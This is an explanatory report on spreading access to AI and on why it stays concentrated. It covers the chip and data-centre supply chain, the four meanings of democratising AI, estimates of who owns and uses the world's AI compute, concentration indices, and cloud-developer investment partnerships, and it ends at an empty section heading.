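# Democratic diffusion of AI: spreading access to computing power and models, and what keeps them concentrated

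## What is concentrated, and what "democratic diffusion" means

The democratic diffusion of AI is a diplomatic phrase for spreading artificial intelligence, and the means of producing it, beyond the few companies and countries that now hold most of both. The phrase came into common use in February 2026, when governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI, and took note of a voluntary charter of that name. People in nearly every country use AI systems, but a handful of companies, mostly American, train the strongest ones and own most of the machines that run them. Proposals for changing this include public supercomputers, international funds, free downloads of models and competition law. These would not all spread the same thing, because AI has a supply chain that runs from chip factories in Taiwan to phone apps, and different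 owners control different parts of it.

### From a question to a chip factory

Suppose a student in Lucknow types a question into ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. She sees the application, which has a text box, a login and perhaps a monthly limit. Very little is scarce at this layer, since any competent software firm can build such an interface. But the student can use the service only on terms set by OpenAI, which decides which countries it operates in, what it charges and whose accounts it closes.

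The application runs on a model, which consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that together turn the words of a question into the words of an answer. To train the model, a developer runs huge quantities of text through it and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Running the finished model to answer someone is called inference. Both training and inference need computing power, or compute. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do that many. A data centre takes around ten seconds to produce a thousand-word answer, but it has to do this work again for every question. Experiments also use compute. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*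 reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither answering users nor training runs.

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, and whoever holds its weights decides who else may use it. Most frontier developers sell API access: customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the developer keeps the weights and can raise the price or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them. Many arrangements fall in between. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case. Somebody leaked them within about a week, and Meta could no longer refuse anyone access.

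Model weights are useless without a machine to run them. Small models fit on a laptop, but the largest need racks of specialised chips, which most firms rent from a cloud service. The biggest providers are among the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centres. Spare capacity is scarce, and the provider chooses its customers and its prices. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto in August 2026 that promised to put "superintelligence" in everyone's hands but conceded that compute will always be finite. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, replied that the owners of the compute will therefore decide how to divide it, however freely they share the models that run on it. Her argument relies on who owns the machines and on the history of regulating networks, rather than on a case of a provider cutting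 a customer off, so it shows that providers have this power but not how they would use it.

The cloud physically consists of very large data centres. The student's question might go to OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI estimates will cost $32 billion to build and equip and will need about as much electricity as Seattle. Electricity is the main constraint at this layer. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. A country with a modest grid can host only a few of these sites, and even in Texas a grid operator or a permit office can delay one.

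A data center's distance from the user adds little to the wait for an answer. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and perhaps 50 to reach Tokyo, while the model takes ten seconds to write a long answer. The student could not tell whether her answer came from Mumbai or Abilene, but her government might care a good deal, because the country where the data center stands can regulate it.

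The racks hold AI chips, processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, cost about $34,000. Nvidia accounts for roughly half of all AI chips sold, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. During such a shortage, a seller can make some buyers wait longer, and a government can forbid sales altogether. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, though a January 2026 rule lets officials approve case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the newest.

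Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them misleads. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform per second, divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

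Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. xAI trained Grok 4 on around 100,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total above 15 million. That total goes out of date quickly, since Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

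H100e is based on specification sheets and doesn't account for memory or how fast chips pass data to one another, which also affect the speed of inference. When Epoch AI allowed for these factors, it found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. H100e is therefore a reasonable measure of who holds how much hardware, but it is less reliable for estimating how many people that hardware can serve.

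Nvidia, like Google, Amazon and AMD, designs its chips and has them made by TSMC in Taiwan, which has about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make, and on high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The bottleneck in this chain can be memory and packaging rather than processor fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon. More processor factories would therefore have done little to increase the supply of AI chips that year.

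The United States has already restricted access at this layer. Its export controls limited Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei had to develop a separate manufacturing chain, which produced roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

A shortage this far down eventually raises prices for the student or limits their use. If inference capacity runs short, Epoch AI expects frontier models to become more expensive for those willing to pay and everyday users to move to smaller models. It also expects those smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best.

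### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

A promise to democratise AI could refer to any of these layers. Seger and colleagues looked at how AI companies used the phrase and found four separate goals.

Democratising use means making it easier for a wide range of people to use AI systems, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet connections. Democratising development means helping more people to design and build them. One example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Over 1,000 volunteers around the world developed it in a year with money from the French government. Democratising profits means spreading the money made from AI more widely. The usual ways to do this are taxes and philanthropy. Another proposal is the Windfall Clause, under which a company commits in advance to give away part of its profits if they exceed, say, 1% of the world's economic output.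 Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over how it is used, built and shared, through parliaments or through citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot.

A policy can deliver the first of these without changing the others. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) described as a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people. Anyone who signed up got a better chatbot for free, which is a real gain in use. But OpenAI kept the right to end the offer at any time, as Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025) noted. In August 2026 the company announced advertising for the Free and Go plans in India, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*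 (2026). The first free years ran out on 4 November 2026, and Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) explained how to avoid the 399-rupee charge that followed. Indian users had no vote on these decisions or on how OpenAI trained the model, and they received neither its weights nor a share of the advertising money. Mass use does influence a product to some extent, since developers learn from it how their systems behave in places they never tested, and Seger and colleagues count that among the reasons for wide release. But the company still decides what to do with the information.

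Releasing an open-weight model can widen access to it without making the decision to release it democratic. Emad Mostaque, then head of the British company Stability AI, defended the free release of its image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology. The release let outsiders build on the model, but Stability AI, which was also unelected, decided to release it.

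Seger and colleagues rank governance above the other three because wider access can do harm as well as good. An AI tool for discovering drugs is very useful to a fairly small circle of pharmaceutical researchers, and somewhat useful to anyone who wants to find a new poison. They argue that wider access is therefore desirable only where the people who will live with the consequences would accept it, and governance is the means of finding out what they would accept. On this view, a decision to restrict a model can be more democratic than a decision to publish it. The paper calls "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term and suggests "broad accessibility" for speakers who mean only wider access.

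This seems right about what the word means, but it is harder to act on, because somebody has to say which public decides. The authors concede that existing democratic institutions work only inside democratic countries, while a model's effects cross borders, and that people who volunteer for consultations mainly represent themselves. Assemblies chosen by lot from many countries would avoid both problems. Meta has run some, but a company that convenes an assembly also chooses the question and can ignore the answer. Until an institution with real authority exists, putting governance first may in practice leave the decision with whoever already holds the model weights.

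### "Diffusion" as diplomats use it

Economists use "diffusion" for the spread of a technology across people, firms and countries, but diplomats use it more loosely. Ninety countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The stated aim of its section on "democratizing AI resources" is affordable access, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. The word "diffusion" appears only in the name of the charter and once in a passage about the spread of AI "use cases", and the declaration does not define it.

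In *India & the Olympics of AI*, Jeremy McKey, a policy fellow at Harvard who attended the summit, suggests that diffusion could mean the number of people with access to AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs who build on them, or the share of the economy that uses AI. The American delegation had a different idea. Its leader, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, urged governments to adopt American chips, data centres and models, offered help with financing them, and said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Washington had recently used the word "diffusion" for a restriction. Kratsios reminded his hosts of the "diffusion framework", a set of export rules from the previous administration that President Trump had repealed and that, in Kratsios's account, had put India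 in a second tier of buyers.

The signatories left "diffusion" undefined, which McKey calls "productive ambiguity". Any definition would have been a problem for some of them. If diffusion meant access to advanced chips, the United States could hardly have signed alongside China while limiting what China may buy. If it meant published weights, governments would have been asking their leading companies to give away their main product. If it meant the number of users, the definition would have suited American companies but offered little to a country that wants its own AI industry. Without a definition, each government could endorse the policy it already had, and the signatories came to include Russia and Ukraine as well as Iran and Israel. But nobody can say when a signatory has fallen short.

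The word "democratic" is no better defined. As McKey observes, the declaration treats democratisation mainly as a matter between states, and an authoritarian government can spread AI through its country as fast as any other. Of the four kinds of AI democratisation that Seger and colleagues distinguish, the declaration covers use and development but barely touches governance.

Kratsios nevertheless makes a serious argument for the American side. He maintains that no country can realistically produce everything AI needs, and that sovereignty lies in owning good technology and running it under one's own laws. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the data centres that American companies sell abroad. The first claim is true even of the United States, which depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Whether the second is true depends on the layer. A government that buys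 such a data centre controls the building and the data in it, but it must still go abroad for the next generation of chips, and for the next model too unless it can train or download one. A free subscription, a public supercomputer or an open-weight release can be judged the same way, by asking which layer it reaches and whether control lies in that layer.

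## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI computing power

How concentrated the world's AI compute looks depends on whether it is counted by owner, user or location. At the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI rents them, and the buildings are in Texas, under American law. Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute, while the five largest American developers of AI models probably use less than half. Cloud companies rent out AI chips in 33 countries, which makes the hardware look far more widely spread than it is.

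### Owners

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of that. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

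These companies don't publish full lists of the chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from sales. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides, and Epoch AI starts from their figures for 2024: about 21% of the revenue from Microsoft, 11% from Meta and 8% each from Amazon and Google. It then compares these shares with each company's spending on buildings and equipment. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that, if its share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its budget. That seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

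Epoch AI must then turn revenue into chips. Big buyers get a discount, so each dollar they spend buys more hardware than the average dollar does. If hyperscalers account for a fraction h of sales and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, their chips per dollar exceed the average by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If they account for half of sales and get a discount of 5% to 10%, they receive about 3% to 6% more chips. Epoch AI simply assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the company that designed them. It then runs the whole calculation many times, drawing a different plausible value for each uncertain input (a Monte Carlo simulation), and reports the median result.

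These estimates involve a fair amount of judgement. The 63% for early 2024 is less certain than the 71%, because the evidence on Oracle before 2025 is thin. Epoch AI's newsletter gave lower figures from the same project, about 60% at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds at the end of 2025, though the rise is much the same. Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely. For instance, it counts all of the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. The data leave out the chips that Meta designs for its own use, so the true share of the five may be slightly higher.

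None of this is likely to bring the hyperscalers' share below half. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the five hyperscalers hold only half of that, as a cautious reading of Nvidia's own statements implies, then with Google's 3.7 million H100e of TPUs they have more than 10 million of the world's 20 million H100e, before counting Amazon's chips.

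CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, is probably the largest owner outside the five, with around 850,000 H100e. xAI had about 550,000, and Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total. Dozens of smaller cloud firms hold most of the rest. Some of them are building "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote but companies usually own. Nvidia got 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from these projects, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

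### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. An article on longform.social lists Epoch AI's estimates for the other four hyperscalers, which makes it possible to calculate the index for owners of AI compute.

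| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71% | 1,239 |

The holdings are rounded, but this has little effect on the total. If the five own 71%, with Google at 25% and Meta at roughly 10%, the other three share 36%. The squares of their shares have the smallest sum when each has 12%, so the five contribute at least 625 + 100 + 3 × 144, or about 1,160. CoreWeave and xAI contribute about 25 points. If no other owner is larger than CoreWeave, the index for the whole world is between roughly 1,260 and 1,370.

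In their December 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800 points. They presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. The index for ownership of AI compute is well below 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If Microsoft, the world's second-largest owner of AI compute, bought Amazon, the third-largest, the index would rise by 2 × 17.5 × 12.5, or about 440 points, to roughly 1,700 to 1,800.

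The index can mislead here because it suits markets in which buyers can choose among all the sellers, and much of this compute isn't for rent. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and Google kept about half of its AI compute for itself. A start-up looking for chips therefore had fewer suppliers to choose from than the score of 1,300 suggests. A regulator would want each company's share of the rental market, which could be quite different from its share of all AI compute.

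Chip design is much more concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. The HHI for these five is about 4,820. This understates concentration among chips for sale, because Google and Amazon were then making chips for their own data centres, which other companies could rent but not buy. Without those two, Nvidia's share rises to 89% and the HHI to about 8,000.

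### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the machines they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had available for research, training and inference in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The estimates don't yet cover any Chinese developers.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
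|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's running compute depends on how fast buyers install their chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and they used 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier and openly tentative estimate, put the five at "probably" under half and OpenAI alone at 10% to 15%. If installation takes three months,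 the five contribute only about 325 points to an HHI of users, although the unknown users of the remaining compute would add to it.

The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia models as other buyers. As a check, it also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

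The figure for Anthropic is less certain. It starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison, and Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, or capacity that arrived late in the year, could explain part of the difference between the capacity and spending ratios.

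Google DeepMind's share of Google's compute involves more guesswork still. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, so that

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

of the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running, or about 1.6 million. DeepMind's true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. At Meta the large competing use is advertising and the choice of posts to show people, which rely on big AI models of their own and take perhaps half of the company's chips.

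Social media feeds, such as Instagram's, and online adverts use a lot of the remaining compute. Epoch AI suggests that some may also go to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, but it doesn't have a full breakdown. A policy that moved chips from frontier developers to other users therefore wouldn't necessarily help the people whom advocates of wider access have in mind.

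The use of compute can also shift quickly between companies without a change in ownership. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, another frontier developer, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. The ranking in the table may already be out of date, and whether a few developers will come to use most of the world's compute depends on how fast the total grows.

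### Countries

All five hyperscalers are American, so American companies own at least 71% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese share is just over 5%, less than that of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta alone. This counts only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5% and 13%. The share also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

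Counting only AI supercomputers gives China a higher share. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) puts the United States at roughly 75% of their total computing power as of April 2025 and China at around 15%. Differences in coverage and timing help explain the gap between the two Chinese figures. The higher one covers large machines in spring 2025, while the lower one covers all official chip sales up to the end of a year in which Nvidia's official exports to China paused and American purchases rose sharply. China is a distant second on both measures. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds an estimated 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026.

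American companies build many data centres abroad, so ownership doesn't show where the machines are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks individual sites using satellite images and permits, but by September 2026 its 86 sites covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Researchers at Oxford instead counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, each named after a nearby city, that customers can choose to rent from. Providers list their regions and the chips available in each, so anyone can check the count.

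*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorts countries by the best Nvidia chip that customers could rent there from six American and Chinese providers in October 2023. Countries with the A100 of 2020 or the newer H100 belonged to the "Compute North", because those chips are suitable for training models. Countries with nothing better than the V100 of 2017 belonged to the "Compute South", where the hardware is more useful for inference. Countries with no AI chips for rent were "Compute Deserts". Thirty countries had some AI chips, with 17 in the North and 13 in the South according to the paper's country table.

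The researchers later repeated the census with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, and that the 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries could host training, and the other nine had hardware only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips for rent from these providers, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes more than 150 countries as having "virtually no access" to compute for training advanced models. This slightly overstates the problem, because a developer in Nairobi can rent chips in Ireland if she has the money and the provider accepts her, although her government has little say over what happens there.

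In the newer census the European Union had 27 regions with AI chips, the United States 26 and China 22. The United States had 20% of the world's total, but this is plainly not its share of AI compute, because the census counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors knew this and asked ten experts, three of them at cloud providers, how many chips the regions held. None was willing or able to give numbers, but they generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The census also omits private data centres such as Meta's and xAI's.

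The census measures the reach of a country's law. But a government may not fully control even a site on its own territory if a foreign company runs it, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centres outside the United States.

The OECD's *AI compute* has automated the method by querying providers' systems directly. It sorts locations by whether their chips can train models, only adapt existing ones, or only run them. It still can't determine how many chips there are, and it puts the A100 in the same top tier as chips several generations newer. Six large providers opened 15 cloud regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon's new locations included Mexico, New Zealand and Thailand. But a new cloud region doesn't necessarily contain AI chips, and one that does may add very little to a world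 total that now grows by millions of H100e each quarter.

### Developers near the frontier

Having the most compute does not guarantee having the best model. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Anthropic and OpenAI led in agentic coding, with Google DeepMind behind them but still competitive and Meta spending heavily to catch up. Both leaders rented their machines, one of them partly from Google, a direct competitor.

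The gap between developers can be measured by how long ago the leader's models performed as well as a follower's do now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones (whose developers keep the weights private) since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It was longer in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model in October 2026, and it scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

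The number of developers "near" the leader therefore depends on the task and the cut-off. At least one maker of open-weight models is within four months of the leader in general ability, but none is that close in cybersecurity. Still, a lag of about half a year is small compared with the gap in hardware. Chinese companies own perhaps a tenth as much compute as American companies, yet one of them trained a model within seven months of the frontier in a demanding field. The ability to build a strong model has spread further than the ability to run one for hundreds of millions of people, which takes far more chips.

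### Researchers

Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, equivalent to about 900,000 H100 chips, went to research and to training models. University scientists work on a smaller scale, and companies' AI supercomputers now outpace those of academia and government. Bianchini and colleagues tried to find out how this gap affects science. They collected records of more than five million AI papers published between 2000 and 2024 and, separately, over 200,000 papers whose acknowledgements thanked a supercomputing centre or mentioned similar machines. They then looked at papers that combined AI and supercomputing.

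Papers that used both AI and a supercomputer were more likely to be novel, meaning that they introduced a term that later papers took up. After adjusting for the authors' institutions and earlier citations, the researchers estimated the chance of this at about 16% for these papers and 5% for papers that used neither. In biochemistry and genetics, 5% of the papers that used both were among the most-cited 1% in their field, five times the share expected by chance. Countries with more supercomputing capacity also published more of these breakthrough papers. Inequality between countries in AI and supercomputing publications has risen sharply over the past decade, while in other research it has stayed level or fallen slightly.

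It is harder to show that the computers caused the breakthroughs. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that strong research groups at rich universities get supercomputer time more easily and might have written the better papers anyway. Their method also identifies who used a supercomputer but not who applied for time on one and didn't get it. It misses around a third of the papers that used one because their acknowledgements don't mention it.

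Only about 1% of AI papers mentioned a supercomputer. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that much AI research runs on more modest equipment. If so, a shortage of computing power holds back a small but important part of the field. But scientists also choose their questions to fit the machines they have. If this is common, some of the other 99% of papers came from researchers who would have attempted something larger with more computing power, and a count of publications doesn't show which ones.

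## Market forces that concentrate compute and models

A company with the best AI model can earn more than its rivals, rent more compute with the money, and use that compute to train a better model. This loop explains much of the concentration in AI. But newcomers have broken into it more than once, and some steps are less reliable than others.

### From training costs to revenue and back

The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start with what a model costs. A developer pays once to train it, pays smaller sums to adapt it to particular jobs, and then pays a little each time it answers a question. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Google would have had to spend this whether the model ended up with a thousand users or a hundred million. If F is the training bill, N the number of users and c the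 cost of serving each one, then

average cost per user = F ÷ N + c

Training a model for $130 million costs $130 per user if it has a million users, but $1.30 if it has 100 million, so a large developer can undercut a small one that sells an equally good model. The same model can also edit essays, plan holidays and find errors in code, which lets its developer spread the training cost across many industries.

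More compute generally produces a better model. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and model performance. These make enormous training runs less risky, and developers have responded by increasing the compute used to train leading models about fourfold a year.

A better model then has to bring in money, as Anthropic's did in early 2026. The company's annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. In April it agreed to large expansions of its deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute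 in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

The step from a better model to more revenue is the least reliable. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original version, by Korinek and Vipra's count. On a public leaderboard where people compare answers with little other information, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

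At such prices, nobody recovers the cost of training. Fierce competition can therefore lead to concentration later, because only companies with rich investors or another profitable business can keep paying for new models. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could eventually "tip" towards one or two firms. An early lead can also outlast the technical advantage that created it. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI.

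xAI is their main example of a successful newcomer. It reached third place on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that anyone with enough money could enter the market. What happened next is less encouraging for would-be entrants. By spring 2026 xAI was renting out Colossus 1 to Anthropic, presumably because its competitor could make more money from the chips.

Data and staff reinforce the loop to a lesser extent. Large technology companies own emails, videos and search records that nobody else can train on. In one survey, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a newcomer finds less free text than OpenAI did. Developers can partly replace missing data with text that models generate, but this takes more compute. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models also tend to prefer employers with the most chips.

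### Buying ahead of everyone else

*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX ran at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times the rate in late 2022 and three times that in early 2025. These totals cover all of the companies' capital spending. On a broader measure, American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024.

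Most of the extra money has gone to a few suppliers of chips, memory and networking equipment, such as Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix, which can't expand as fast as their customers would like. In a shortage, buyers benefit from being able to sign contracts for several years' supply. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists this among the advantages of large firms. A university with an annual grant can hardly do the same. It also pays more when the largest buyers expand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

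Designing chips in-house is another advantage of size. Google and Amazon can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin on chips they design themselves, but they need to use a great many to cover the design cost. A large AI developer is a useful partner because it can test the chips and then fill data centres with them. Anthropic, for example, helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips. In-house design reduces concentration in the chip market by weakening Nvidia's hold on chip design, but adds to it in the cloud market by strengthening the hyperscalers against smaller companies.

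Anthropic has begun to move in the opposite direction, from models into infrastructure. In its stock market listing documents, quoted by Klein, it said it was developing its own data-centre infrastructure, partly to reduce its dependence on cloud companies. It plans to lease the sites but buy some of the equipment directly. If this succeeds, Anthropic will need Amazon and Google less, but start-ups will have one more large customer ahead of them in the queue for chips.

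### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic could not have paid for their early growth out of sales, and much of the money came from the companies that rent them compute. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the FTC, the US competition and consumer regulator, examined three of these partnerships using internal documents as well as public information.

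| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The figures come from public reports up to January 2025, and Amazon's excludes any commitment tied to its latest $4 billion. FTC staff call the arrangement "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $4 billion on that company's services. The investor gets its cash back as revenue and keeps its shares in the developer. It still has to pay for chips and electricity, but it can rent the chips to somebody else if the developer fails. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

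The developer gets compute at a discount, sometimes a much larger one than cloud companies advertise to the public. In return, it may give up some independence. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Some partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's research or finances, and one company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. The cloud company could use that information to plan its data centres, while a smaller cloud company would have to guess.

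One company publicly denied that its investment depended on the cloud contract, saying different teams had negotiated the two, but internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw them as linked. The report covers only three partnerships and does not conclude that they broke the law. FTC staff said cloud companies might restrict compute for their partners' rivals but did not show that any had.

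These investments have in some ways made the market for models less concentrated. Without them, Google might have faced much weaker competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. The contracts also did not bind developers permanently. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, but OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI gained a choice of providers, though mainly among the same few large companies.

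### How quickly the leaders' share could grow

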